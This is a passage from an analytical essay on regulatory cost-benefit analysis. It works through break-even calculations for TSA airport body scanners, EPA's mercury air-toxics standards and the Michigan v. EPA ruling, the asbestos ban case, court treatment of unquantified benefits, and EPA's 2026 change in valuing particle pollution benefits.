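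The annual death count alone would be a poor test of the camera rule. The rule itself prevents 13 to 15 deaths a year out of about 210, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 14 (the square root of 210, if the deaths are independent). Comparing crash rates in similar cars with and without cameras would be more informative. But more accurate crash data would not resolve the main disagreement, which is over what convenience and a family's grief are worth. An agency could survey owners about convenience and revise the $30, but it is much harder to identify evidence that would lead it to revise a figure for grief.

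## Airport body scanners and the break-even test for rare attacks

Unlike backover crashes and prison assaults, attempts to carry a bomb onto an airliner at a US airport are so rare that there are almost none to count. An economist can estimate what a destroyed airliner would cost, but not the annual chance of losing one to a bomb or how much a body scanner reduces that chance.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, began installing scanners in 2008 to find plastic weapons and explosives that metal detectors miss. In 2011 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to consult the public, which it had not done. The resulting rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), authorized a programme that already had about 793 machines at 157 airports. TSA put the cost at $2.1 billion for 2008 to 2017, or $204.57 million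 a year at a 7 percent discount rate. Staff account for more than half of the cost.

The 2013 proposal contained no break-even analysis. Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Report Card* (2013) gave the proposal three points out of five for its treatment of benefits and two for its treatment of alternatives. Members of the public asked TSA either to estimate how much scanners reduce the probability of an attack or to calculate how many attacks scanners would have to prevent to break even. TSA did the break-even calculation.

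### The agency's threshold

The calculation is the one OMB later recommended, in 2023, for disasters of unknown probability:

required cut in annual probability = annual cost ÷ loss from one attack.

TSA imagined a passenger detonating a bomb on each of five types of aircraft. In the full analysis, reprinted in TSA's *CEI v. DHS No. 16 1135 Joint Appendix Volume 1* (2016), TSA assumed that the plane would crash and everyone aboard would die. It valued each death at $9.1 million and added the price of the aircraft and about $0.9 million for the emergency response.

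An Airbus A320 carries up to 156 people and flies 85 percent full on average. With $97.9 million for the aircraft and the emergency response, the loss is

$97.9 million + (156 × 0.85 × $9.1 million) = $1,305 million.

The scanners then have to cut the annual probability of such an attack by

$204.57 million ÷ $1,305 million = 0.157,

or 15.7 percentage points. TSA expressed this as one attack averted every 6.38 years. The table adds the required cut in probability to the agency's own results.

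| Aircraft | Loss | Required cut in annual probability | One attack averted every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-700 | $1,075 million | 19.0 points | 5.3 years |
| Airbus A320 | $1,305 million | 15.7 points | 6.4 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | $1,434 million | 14.3 points | 7.0 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2,791 million | 7.3 points | 13.6 years |
| Airbus A380 | $4,811 million | 4.3 points | 23.5 years |

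The three smaller aircraft are among the five types that US travellers used most in 2014, so five to seven years is the more typical result.

TSA never stated whether the scanners meet any of these thresholds, and wrote that the analysis "does not attempt to measure the precise decrease in risk." If the annual chance of losing an A320 this way was below 15.7 percent before the scanners arrived, even a perfect scanner could not break even on these losses. The agency had a separate analysis of risk reduction but kept it classified. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013), in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment that shares the rule's title, objected that agencies can publish such analyses without revealing technical details or threat information. The public version reports only that a successful attack generally becomes less likely as TSA deploys more scanners, so readers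 cannot tell whether the annual chance falls by 15 percentage points or by a hundredth of a point.

The agency also calculated a threshold for one alternative, keeping the metal detectors and patting down 80 percent of the passengers who would otherwise go through a scanner. This would cost $497 million a year and would have to avert an attack every 2.2 to 9.7 years to break even. TSA gave neither a cost nor a threshold for two other alternatives, swabbing random passengers for traces of explosives and scanning random passengers, because it considered them less effective. But a less effective measure can still have higher net benefits if it is cheap enough. Farber criticized the prison analysis for the same kind of omission.

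### What the threshold leaves out

Some omissions make the scanners look worse than they are. TSA left out the wider economic damage from an attack, although it cited an estimate that the September 11 attacks reduced US output by $60 billion. It also did not estimate the value of deterrence.

Other omissions make the scanners look better. TSA discusses lost privacy at length in its analysis but could not put a value on it, and its summary table lists unquantified costs as "N/A." Officers screened about 280 million passengers with the machines in 2015. If passengers would pay an average of 73 cents each to avoid the intrusion, the loss of privacy would cost as much as the whole programme.

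Critics also argued that scanners would lead some travellers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying. TSA replied that it had found no evidence of such a shift. But at $9.1 million per death, just 22 additional road deaths a year would roughly double the rule's cost. The D.C. Circuit later considered the privacy and driving arguments in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security* and found none strong enough to justify a published opinion.

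### An independent estimate

TSA's critics relied mainly on *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners for Airline Passenger Security Screening* (2011), by the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller. They also calculated the attack rate at which the scanners' benefits would equal their costs, but they included an explicit estimate of how much the scanners help.

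Their model follows a suicide bomber through a series of obstacles. Ten layers of security, such as intelligence work, the no-fly list and checkpoint officers, each have a 10 percent chance of stopping the bomber before boarding. Passengers and crew then have an even chance of intervening. The bomb has a 75 percent chance of going off, and an explosion has a 75 percent chance of bringing down the plane. Without scanners, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

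0.9¹⁰ × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 9.8 percent.

The analysis assumes that scanners have a 50 percent chance of defeating the plot in each of three ways: finding the bomb, forcing the bomber to use a less reliable detonator, and forcing the bomber to carry a smaller charge. One attempt in eight would survive all three, so the plot's chance of success falls by 8.6 percentage points, from 9.8 to 1.2 percent. To allow for uncertainty, the analysis uses a range of 5 to 10 points for this reduction, with an average of 7.5.

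They estimated that a successful attack would cost between $2 billion, for the passengers and the plane, and $50 billion, if the economic damage approached that of September 11. The average was $26 billion. They put the cost of the scanners at $1.2 billion a year, for the 1,800 machines TSA was then planning to buy. The break-even attack rate is therefore

$1.2 billion ÷ ($26 billion × 0.075) = 0.615 a year,

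or more than one attack every two years.

They also calculated that it would take 1.6 to 3.3 attacks a year to be 90 percent sure that the scanners' benefits exceed their costs. That figure should carry less weight, for the same reasons as the 95 percent certainty that the Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted OMB to require. Stewart and Mueller argue that governments should be risk-neutral, which makes 0.615 the relevant result.

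### Putting the two results on one scale

Stewart and Mueller's threshold of one attack every two years counts different events from TSA's thresholds of one every five to 24 years, so it is not as much more demanding as it sounds. Opponents of the rule cited it in their comments as far more demanding. TSA counted planes that would have crashed without the scanners. In Stewart and Mueller's formula, the 0.615 has to be the number of attempts per year, although they describe it as attacks that would "otherwise" succeed. Existing obstacles would stop about nine in ten of these attempts anyway. With 0.615 attempts a year, scanners prevent 0.615 × 0.075 = 0.046 crashes a year, or one every 22 years, which is close to the easiest of TSA's five thresholds.

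The rest of the disagreement comes from costs and losses. If a is the number of attempts a year, r the cut in each attempt's chance of success, L the loss and C the annual cost, the scanners break even when

a × r × L = C.

The table combines each side's cost with each side's loss, using the A320 for TSA, and holds r at 7.5 points.

| Annual cost | Loss from one crash | Crashes to prevent | Attempts needed |
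|---|---|---|---|
| $205 million | $1.3 billion | 1 in 6.4 years | 2.1 a year |
| $205 million | $26 billion | 1 in 127 years | 1 in 9.5 years |
| $1.2 billion | $1.3 billion | 1 in 1.1 years | 12 a year |
| $1.2 billion | $26 billion | 1 in 22 years | 1 in 1.6 years |

The second row, which neither side published, is the most favourable to the scanners. TSA's break-even analysis left out indirect losses, even though TSA told commenters that counting only the direct cost of a crash missed much of the harm. Its critics had included up to $50 billion in indirect losses.

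The second row may be too favourable, because $205 million a year pays for fewer than half of the 1,800 machines in the critics' estimate. With fewer machines, more bombers would avoid them, and r would be lower. The estimates also differ in the cost per machine. Stewart and Mueller used an earlier TSA estimate of $650,000 a year, while the rule's figures for 2015 come to about $300,000. One reason is that between the proposal and the final rule, TSA switched to counting only the hours staff spend operating scanners, which cut its estimate by $99 million a year.

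### Which layer gets the credit

In the 2011 model, a scanner that was the only obstacle between a bomber and a crash would cut the chance of success from 100 to 12.5 percent, or by 87.5 percentage points. When intelligence officers, alert passengers and badly made bombs might also prevent the crash, an equally effective scanner cuts the chance by 8.6 points. An RIA has to use the smaller figure because its baseline already includes those other obstacles.

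TSA rightly used screening with metal detectors as its baseline, but gave readers little help in applying it. The agency's list of dangerous items found by scanners includes a loaded .38 calibre gun in an ankle holster in Detroit, which a metal detector should also have caught. The break-even threshold of one attack every 6.4 years is also hard to apply, because a foiled plot counts towards it only if the bomber would have got past every other obstacle and destroyed the plane.

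Separate break-even analyses can also count the same averted attack several times. At $1.3 billion per attack, a $205 million programme needs to avert one every 6.4 years, which may sound plausible. But Americans spend about $10 billion a year on aviation security (Stewart and Mueller, 2018, *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*), and by the same test all that spending would have to avert nearly eight attacks a year to break even. Some of the money protects against hijackings, but an agency that tests each programme alone would never notice how many attacks the programmes must avert in total.

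The 2018 paper estimates what each layer adds when all the others are in place. Together, the layers, including the chance that the bomb or the explosion fails, stop 93.1 percent of attempts by a terrorist organization. Removing the whole checkpoint, including its document checkers, would lower this by only 3.5 points. The scanners are just one part of the checkpoint, so by this estimate they cannot add the 7.5 points that the same authors allowed in 2011. With 0.15 attempts a year and a loss of $25 billion, both figures from the 2018 paper, 3.5 points are worth

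0.15 × 0.035 × $25 billion = $131 million a year.

That is less than the $205 million the scanners cost, even if they are credited with everything the checkpoint does. But Stewart and Mueller assign half of each measure's cost to stopping attacks and half to deterring them. If TSA did the same, it would assign $102 million of the scanners' cost to stopping attacks, and the scanners might pass the break-even test.

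Testing each layer as if it were the last one added can also understate what the layers are worth together. Suppose two layers each stop half of the attempts that reach them. Together they stop 75 percent, but removing either one lowers the total by only 25 points. Each could fail a cost-benefit test on its 25 points even though the pair is well worth having. An agency that cut both because each had failed would lose all 75 points. Agencies should therefore test combinations of layers as well as single ones.

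### Evidence that would help

TSA could have narrowed the disagreement most easily by adding indirect losses to its table. Stewart and Mueller cite one study that put the loss from a missile attack on an airliner at more than $15 billion and another that put it at $214 billion to $420 billion, which they consider too high. Even a rough range would have shown that the result depends more on indirect losses than on the type of aircraft.

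In their 2018 paper, Stewart and Mueller estimated the attack rate from past incidents. They found one suspected attempt to carry a bomb aboard at a US airport in about 30 years, or 3.3 percent a year. Counting two attacks that began abroad gives 12.5 percent, which they rounded up to 15. If scanners cut each attempt's chance of success by 7.5 percentage points and cost $205 million a year, they break even at a 15 percent attack rate when a crash costs about $18 billion. At 3.3 percent, a crash would have to cost about $82 billion, well above their upper limit.

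The lower rate makes sense because American scanners screen only passengers who board in the United States. TSA cited four plots as evidence of the threat. The 2001 shoe bomber and the 2009 underwear bomber both boarded abroad, and the 2010 bombs were in printer cartridges. The fourth plot involved a device that al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch had developed by 2012, and TSA did not describe anyone trying to take it through an American checkpoint.

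The years without a successful attack are also weak evidence that such attacks are rare. One commenter pointed out that no attack from a US airport had succeeded since 2001, even before the scanners arrived. TSA replied that the lack of attacks suggested that its scanners were working. But scanners cannot explain the lack of successful attacks from 2002 to 2009, when very few passengers went through one. If bombers had been destroying a plane every 6.4 years on average, the chance of eight years without a loss would be about 29 percent. If the true rate was 1.5 percent a year (15 percent attempts, of which a tenth succeed), the chance would be about 89 percent. The eight years without a loss therefore favour the lower rate by about three to one, which is too little to decide between the two.

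Red-team tests, in which government testers try to smuggle fake bombs past officers, could measure how well the scanners work. The most useful test would compare lanes with scanners to lanes with only metal detectors, because the difference in detection is what the rule adds. TSA mentions covert tests by the department's inspector general in 2015 and the improvements that followed, but does not report the results. Publishing exact failure rates could help an attacker, but a broad range for the difference would reveal much less.

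Experts can supply estimates where tests are missing or secret. For most layers, Stewart and Mueller chose a phrase such as "probably not" and converted it into a probability, in that case 25 percent. They gave the checkpoint a 30 percent chance of stopping a bomber. Other researchers expected about 50 percent, and a former chief risk officer at TSA estimated 75 to 85 percent. In earlier government tests, however, checkpoints often missed concealed bombs. A formal survey of independent experts would at least show whether people with the same information agree. Still, raising the estimate from 30 to 45 percent only increases the checkpoint's contribution from 3.5 to 4.5 points, and uncertainty about the attack rate and the losses matters more.

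### When the attacker adapts

Terrorists, unlike floods, may seek out the weakest defences, so past frequencies are a poor guide to what would happen if the defences changed. Attempts may be rare partly because terrorists expect to fail. Suppose scanners halve the number of attempts, from 0.30 a year to 0.15. In the 2011 model, the annual chance of losing a plane is then 0.15 × 1.2 percent = 0.18 percent with scanners and 0.30 × 9.8 percent = 2.94 percent without them. Scanners therefore reduce the chance by 2.76 percentage points, compared with 1.29 if they had no effect on the number of attempts. The loss at which a $205 million programme breaks even falls from about $16 billion to $7.4 billion.

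The doubling is invented, and TSA had no better figure. In the Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough?*, Mueller describes a 2017 report in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, criticized TSA because it could not evaluate how well its security layers deter attacks.

Scanners can also lose value if attackers adapt, for example by choosing an airport without them or recruiting an employee. In 2016 an airport worker in Somalia handed a laptop containing a bomb to a passenger who had already cleared security. Stewart and Mueller modelled a similar plot in the United States by setting the contribution of the checkpoint and several other airport measures to zero. The remaining obstacles still stopped 88.3 percent of attempts in the model, so they concluded that adaptation would not greatly improve a bomber's odds. This result is reassuring about aviation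 security as a whole, but it doesn't support the scanners, which contribute nothing in this scenario.

A deterred bomber may also attack something else. When commenters raised this, TSA answered that the existence of other targets did not prevent it from protecting air travel. That is reasonable as a description of the agency's job, but an RIA covers harm to the whole country, so it should subtract the damage done by diverted attacks from the scanners' benefits. If every bomber who gave up on an A320 killed 30 people in a train station instead, the net loss avoided would fall from $1,305 million to $1,032 million, and the scanners would have to divert an attack about every five years to break even.

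## The mercury rule and what courts accept as evidence of benefits

The camera, prison and scanner rules all took effect although nobody had fully valued their benefits. A similar gap in valuing the benefits of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s limits on mercury from power plants led to a Supreme Court case and a decade of reversals. Across administrations, the evidence about mercury changed less than the weight EPA gave to effects it could not measure.

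### A $9.6 billion rule with $5 million in mercury benefits

Burning coal releases mercury, which settles in lakes and rivers and builds up in fish. People take it in mainly by eating the fish, and it does the most harm to the developing brain. EPA's studies from the 1990s described children who walked and talked late, or had cerebral palsy, after their mothers were heavily exposed during pregnancy.

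In 2012 EPA issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which limit mercury, arsenic, lead and other toxic pollutants from coal- and oil-fired power plants. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), EPA estimated in its regulatory impact analysis that the cost would be $9.6 billion a year and the monetized benefits of cutting toxic pollutants would be $4 million to $6 million. The estimated costs were 1,600 to 2,400 times as large as those benefits.

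The benefit was so small because EPA monetized only one effect of mercury in one group of people: the IQ points lost by children whose mothers eat freshwater fish that the family catches. EPA estimated that the rule would raise the IQ of about 244,000 such children by an average of 0.0021 points, or about 510 points in total. It valued each point at roughly $8,000 to $12,000, mostly in future earnings, which gives the $4 million to $6 million.

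The analysis included the toxic pollutants' other effects but gave them no dollar value. Legal Planet's *MATS Rules Declared Invalid in Michigan v. EPA, 5-4* (2015), a comment published on the day of the ruling, mentions damage to the heart, the nervous system and genes.

The equipment that removes toxic metals also removes fine particles and sulphur dioxide, which cause far more deaths than the metals do. Counting these side benefits raised the rule's total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year. The benefits included 4,200 to 11,000 fewer premature deaths, 4,700 fewer non-fatal heart attacks and 540,000 fewer lost days of work. More than 99.9 percent of the monetized benefits came from pollutants that the rule did not target.

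With the side benefits included, the rule's benefits exceed its costs by at least $27 billion a year, even if the unquantified effects of mercury are worth nothing. Without the side benefits, those effects would have to be worth almost $9.6 billion a year for the rule to break even. That is about 1,900 times the value EPA put on the lost IQ, or 960 statistical lives a year at a round $10 million each.

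### What the Supreme Court decided

For most industries, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate toxic emissions once they pass a certain amount. Congress treated power plants differently because it expected new controls on acid rain to reduce their toxic emissions as well. It told EPA to study the hazards that would remain and to regulate the plants only if the agency found regulation "appropriate and necessary."

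EPA made that finding in 2000 and repeated it in 2012. It called regulation appropriate because the emissions were dangerous and controls existed, and necessary because the rest of the act would not remove the danger. It refused to consider cost at this stage but did consider it later, when it set the emission limits.

The Court held, five to four, that this refusal was unreasonable. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it was not even rational to impose "billions of dollars in economic costs in return for a few dollars" in benefits. He compared EPA to someone who decides to buy a Ferrari without considering the price because he plans to consider it when he chooses the sound system.

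The majority defined cost broadly enough that any disadvantage could count, including harm the regulation itself might do to health or the environment. Under that definition, a forgone benefit would also be a cost.

But the Supreme Court did not require EPA to give every advantage and disadvantage a dollar value. It let the agency decide how to account for cost, within the limits of reasonable interpretation.

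The rule's supporters asked the Court to uphold it because total benefits far exceeded costs once the side benefits were included. Scalia refused, citing a principle from a 1943 case that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. EPA had conceded that the RIA "played no role" in its finding, so the Court did not decide whether the agency could have relied on the side benefits.

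It also gave no guidance on how much weight unquantified benefits deserve. Scalia acknowledged that EPA could not fully quantify the benefits of cutting toxic emissions, then calculated his ratio from the part it had quantified. "A few dollars" fairly describes the benefits only if the unquantified ones are small, and nobody had shown that they were.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that EPA had to consider cost before imposing limits but disagreed about when, because EPA cannot know what a rule will cost until it has sorted the plants into groups and set a limit for each. The minimum limits match what the cleanest 12 percent of plants in a group already achieve, and Kagan reasoned that those emission levels must have been affordable. Scalia replied that other laws might have forced those plants to clean up regardless of cost.

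Kagan was right that an early estimate would be poor, but the majority did not require a good one. EPA could have met the majority's test with a rough range and an explanation, so the two sides differed less in practice than the tone of their opinions suggests.

### Three more findings on the same effects

The case went back to the D.C. Circuit, which left the limits in force while EPA reconsidered. By the time EPA finished in April 2016, most plants had installed the equipment. The later findings mattered mainly because the limits needed a lawful basis and another industry or administration might use the same reasoning.

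| Finding | Conclusion | Unquantified toxic effects | Side benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Appropriate and necessary | Part of the hazard, with no comparison to cost | Not used |
| 2016 | Appropriate and necessary | Serious enough to justify an affordable cost | Used in a second, separate argument |
| 2020 | Not appropriate and necessary | Too little to close the gap with costs | Given little weight |
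| 2023 | Appropriate and necessary | Given substantial weight | Used in a second, separate argument |

In 2016 EPA argued mainly that the industry could afford the rule. The cost was about 3 percent of the industry's revenue from selling electricity, and EPA had projected that prices would rise by about the same percentage. EPA weighed these effects against the dangers of mercury and the other pollutants, including dangers with no dollar value. The argument meets the Court's demand to consider cost, but it doesn't show that the benefits exceed the cost, because an industry may be able to afford a rule even when they don't. EPA offered the full benefit-cost comparison, with the side benefits, as a second, independent reason for the rule.

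In 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, EPA concluded that the rule's cost was grossly out of proportion to the $4 million to $6 million in quantified mercury benefits. It considered the unquantified effects but thought they were unlikely to change the result. It gave the fine-particle benefits little weight because other parts of the Clean Air Act deal with particles. The agency still kept the emission limits.

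Its argument about particles is somewhat persuasive as a reading of the statute, because Congress asked whether power plants' toxic emissions justified regulation. A rule whose benefits come almost entirely from reducing particles may also be an expensive way to get those benefits, so an agency should at least compare it with a rule that reduces particles directly.

It is weak economics, though. A death avoided is worth the same whichever pollutant would have caused it, and the 2003 Circular directs agencies to count side benefits and side harms by the same standards. Scalia's own opinion also makes side benefits difficult to exclude, because he treated possible health damage from pollution controls as an obvious reason to consider cost. If EPA must count those harms, it is hard to see why it should ignore the deaths that the controls incidentally prevent.

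Under Joe Biden, EPA revoked the 2020 finding in 2023. It weighed all the circumstances together, including newer evidence on heart disease and the risks to people with the highest exposure, such as families who depend on fish they catch. It also concluded that the rule had cost much less than the 2012 estimate, which would fit the pattern of overestimated costs that Harrington and his colleagues found in other rules.

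The 2020 and 2023 findings imply different answers to whether the unquantified effects could be worth several billion dollars a year. If the agency had expressed the gap as 960 statistical lives, or fewer after correcting the costs, doctors and toxicologists would have had a number to dispute instead of phrases like "grossly disproportionate" and "substantial weight," which are much harder to check.

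### The 2024 amendments and their repeal

EPA tightened the standards in May 2024. *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), the EPA notice that repealed most of these changes, describes three of them. The agency cut coal plants' limit on particles, which it uses as a stand-in for toxic metals, from 0.030 to 0.010 pounds per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. It cut the mercury limit for plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, from 4.0 to 1.2 pounds per trillion Btu. It also required all plants to monitor particles continuously.

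In its 2024 analysis, EPA found that the monetized costs of these changes exceeded the monetized benefits. The agency justified the changes partly by the further cuts in toxic metals, for which it had no dollar value.

The repeal drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review such standards within eight years and revise them as "necessary" in light of new technology. In February 2026, EPA decided that the tighter particle limit was not necessary, for two independent reasons. Each ton of pollution removed would cost far more than the agency had accepted for other industries, and little risk remained. EPA had concluded in 2020, and confirmed in 2024, that the 2012 limits already protected public health with an ample margin of safety.

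Cost per ton, like other cost-effectiveness figures, does not account for differences in harm. A ton of arsenic emitted upwind of a city does more harm than a ton emitted over an empty plain. The second reason is better, because when an earlier rule has removed most of a pollutant, the unquantified benefit of removing the rest is likely to be smaller. But a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable does not mean that reducing it has no benefit.

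EPA estimated that the repeal would save $78 million a year at a 3 percent discount rate, or $670 million in total from 2028 to 2037. At $10 million per statistical life, the repeal would do more harm than good if the 2024 limits would have saved more than about eight lives a year, counting deaths from both particles and toxic metals. That threshold is far lower than 960, and experts could plausibly estimate whether the limits would have met it.

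EPA gave a different reason for lignite plants. It said that their fuels and boilers vary so much that it had too little data in 2024 to show that the plants could meet the limit. A larger estimate of mercury's harm would not answer this objection, which is about the evidence for feasibility.

The repeal took effect on April 27, 2026, according to the official notice reproduced in a court filing by the environmental law group Earthjustice. *EPA Rolls Back Power Plant Air Toxics Updates, Reverting to 2012 MATS Framework*, a law-firm article on JD Supra, reports that a coalition of 20 environmental and health organizations sued in March to overturn the repeal. A separate case challenges a 2025 proclamation in which Trump gave certain plants two more years to comply. Mealey's *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (2026) reports that the extension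 covers nearly a third of the country's coal plants. The government argued that the repeal left nothing to decide in that case.

The 2012 limits are therefore the ones that apply again. The 2023 finding that supports them is not among the provisions EPA repealed.

If a court has to decide whether side benefits can make a rule "appropriate," it will defer less to EPA than the Supreme Court did in 2015. In 2024, the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But the Court also mentioned "appropriate" as the kind of word Congress uses to give agencies some flexibility.

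### Asbestos and close cases

The best-known judicial statement on unquantified benefits comes from *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), which predates the mercury rule. In that case, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down EPA's 1989 ban on almost all asbestos products, which the agency had issued under the Toxic Substances Control Act.

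EPA had calculated the lives the asbestos ban would save over the next thirteen years, up to 2000, and called any lives saved after that "unquantified benefits." For asbestos pipe, it counted about three lives saved at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each. It argued that the lives saved after 2000 justified this cost.

The court replied that Congress never meant unquantified benefits as "a trump card" that could justify any cost. They could "tip the balance in close cases" but not shift it wholesale. The category was meant for benefits that EPA could not quantify even after its best attempt.

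EPA had not made its best attempt. Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure, and the judges noted that a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the analysis ended. EPA had the exposure data and risk estimates to attempt a longer calculation, which might have helped its case. At $10 million a life, the pipe ban would have needed to save 13 to 23 people in total to justify its cost, including 10 to 20 after 2000. The value of a life in 1989 dollars would have been lower, so the required number would have been higher.

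Other parts of the analysis had similar faults. EPA discounted the benefits from the date of exposure instead of the date of injury. At a 3 percent annual rate, a death thirty years away counts for about 41 percent of an immediate one, so this choice could more than double the apparent benefit. EPA also refused to compare the ban with a workplace that used the control technology already available, so it overstated the baseline risk and made the ban look better than it was. For brakes, it counted high exposure twice, first in calculating the harm and then as a further reason for the ban.

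EPA had also declined to estimate the harm from substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens. The Fifth Circuit said that without that estimate, the agency could not even show that workplaces would become safer.

Where no substitute existed, EPA argued that the ban would encourage companies to invent one. The judges accepted that bans can lead to innovation, but they wanted a stronger case before EPA banned a product on that expectation. EPA pointed out that companies could apply for a waiver if no substitute appeared. The court was not persuaded, because a company would have to prove that it deserved the waiver, and EPA could not lighten its own burden of proof by relying on an invention that might never arrive.

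The statute made EPA's task unusually hard by requiring the "least burdensome" regulation that would adequately reduce the risk, and by requiring courts to look for substantial evidence, a stricter standard than they normally apply to rules. EPA had compared a total ban only with no new regulation, ignoring the costs and benefits of the options in between. Farber made a similar complaint about the prison standards.

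Rothschild (2024), a law review article, describes the act as a dead letter for decades afterwards, because EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals already on the market. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported.

The sentence about close cases has outlasted the statutory wording, but it is a poor guide if agencies take it literally. Whether unquantified benefits justify a rule depends on how large they could be, not on how close the monetized benefits are to the monetized costs. The prison standards were not a close case on their quantified benefits, but a very small reduction in abuse would have covered their cost in prisons and jails. A rule whose monetized benefits fall only $10 million short of its costs could still be a mistake if its unquantified benefit is trivial.

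The court's other instruction, to quantify as much as possible before relying on unquantified benefits, is more useful. It would have stopped EPA from calling deaths after 2000 unquantifiable, but would still let the agency rely on damage to children's brains that no study can yet express in dollars.

### When an agency gives no number

Courts have scrutinized missing numbers most strictly when reviewing financial regulators, although the results vary. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule that would have let shareholders put their own candidates for director on a company's ballot. The SEC neither estimated what companies would spend opposing some of those candidates nor explained why it couldn't, although evidence from earlier contests was available.

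Two years later, the same court upheld a Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) rule whose benefit the agency had not quantified. The rule required more investment funds to register and report on their trading in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. The information was meant to help regulators notice the build-up of risks like those behind the 2008 financial crisis. Business groups complained that the CFTC had not calculated what the data would be worth in preventing future crises.

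Judge David Sentelle wrote in *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2013) that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable." The statute required the Commission to consider and evaluate costs and benefits under five headings, and a discussion in words was enough. He wrote that when Congress wants rigorous quantitative analysis, it says so in the agency's statute.

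The groups also objected that the Commission had poor data on the funds' trading. Collecting that data was one purpose of the rule, so Sentelle refused to let the lack of it block the rule, calling this a catch-22. His reasoning is important for any new risk where the first useful step is to require reports, but it gives more support to an agency seeking information than to one seeking a ban on the same thin evidence.

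The Commission planned a second rule to reconcile its requirements with the SEC's, and the groups wanted it to count what that rule might cost. The court said the Commission had no duty to consider costs that might never arise, and that nobody could calculate the cost of a rule not yet written. The benefits, by contrast, came from requirements that were already final. If the second rule later eliminated those benefits, the groups could challenge it then.

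Sentelle distinguished *Business Roundtable* on a narrow ground. In that case, the SEC had not adequately considered whether existing law already reduced the need for its rule. In a 2010 case about annuities, it had not assessed how much protection state law already gave investors. The SEC had failed to establish a baseline in both cases, while the CFTC had at least examined the SEC's existing oversight. Sentelle did not discuss the *Business Roundtable* court's criticism of missing cost estimates, so his decision is harder to reconcile with that case than his opinion implies.

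The Fifth Circuit was stricter in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023). The SEC had required companies to disclose more about purchases of their own shares, and said it could not quantify most of the effects. Commenters had suggested data and methods for quantifying them. The court held that the SEC had to consider those suggestions, and that it had not properly supported the rule's main claimed benefit, helping investors judge why a company was buying its shares. The court gave the SEC thirty days to fix the analysis, and vacated the rule when it did not.

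An agency can also err by leaving a benefit out of a calculation that puts dollar values on other effects. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the federal appeals court for the western states reviewed fuel economy standards for light trucks, which the agency had set by comparing monetized costs and benefits. The agency assigned values to uncertain effects such as traffic congestion and noise but gave no value to lower carbon dioxide emissions, because published estimates varied so widely. The court found this arbitrary because the estimates, despite their range, did not support a value of zero.

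A simplified example shows why the omission mattered. Suppose a stricter standard would cost another $100 million, save $90 million in fuel and avoid 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Avoiding the carbon dioxide would cover the remaining $10 million if each tonne were worth $2.50. If credible estimates run from $5 to $50 a tonne, the stricter standard is better at every estimate, but an agency that values the avoided carbon dioxide at zero will reject it.

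### Where the decisions conflict

Most of these outcomes are consistent if courts are asking whether the agency could have produced an estimate. The SEC had evidence on the cost of contested elections, NHTSA had a range of values for carbon, and EPA could have extended its asbestos calculation beyond 2000. The courts rejected all three analyses, even though EPA was defending a strict rule and NHTSA a lenient one. The CFTC won its case, and it had no comparable way to estimate how many financial crises its data would prevent.

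Judges disagree about what makes an estimate impossible. In the 2005 mutual fund case, the D.C. Circuit told the SEC to guess at a cost it considered unpredictable. In 2013 the same court did not ask for a guess about financial crises, though an agency could have made one. Omitting an estimate seems riskier for an agency when an opponent has supplied a method for making one, as the SEC's critics did in 2023. The CFTC's critics suggested collecting more market data, and the CFTC answered that they had provided no data that would justify changing the rule.

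This gives well-funded opponents an advantage, because they can pay economists to propose ways of measuring a cost while nobody does the same for a diffuse public benefit. But a judge has few other ways to tell whether an agency couldn't quantify an effect or just found it convenient not to.

The asbestos and derivatives decisions are harder to reconcile. If unquantified benefits can only tip close cases, the derivatives rule should have been at risk of being struck down, since it had compliance costs and no monetized benefits. The statutes explain much of the difference, because Congress told EPA to choose the least burdensome rule but told the CFTC only to consider costs and benefits. But each court also wrote as though it were describing unquantified benefits in general, so lawyers on both sides have language to quote.

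In *Michigan v. EPA*, the majority accepted that an agency can consider cost without a formal calculation, which supports the derivatives decision, but it also expected some proportion between costs and benefits, which supports the asbestos decision. An agency whose rule would cost billions, with a benefit it can describe but not quantify, would have to explain why the benefit might be large enough to justify the cost. The Court has never said how much evidence that explanation needs.

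## EPA's 2026 decision to stop monetizing air pollution benefits

Nearly all of the mercury rule's monetized benefits came from pollutants the rule did not target, mainly fine particles. These particles, known as PM2.5, are at most 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. For decades EPA had put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses its rules would prevent by reducing PM2.5. In January 2026 it announced that it would stop doing so for both PM2.5 and ozone, the main component of smog.

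EPA said it stopped monetizing these benefits because earlier dollar figures had made the estimates look more certain than they were. It did not call the benefits speculative, and it had data and a method for estimating them.

### The turbine rule

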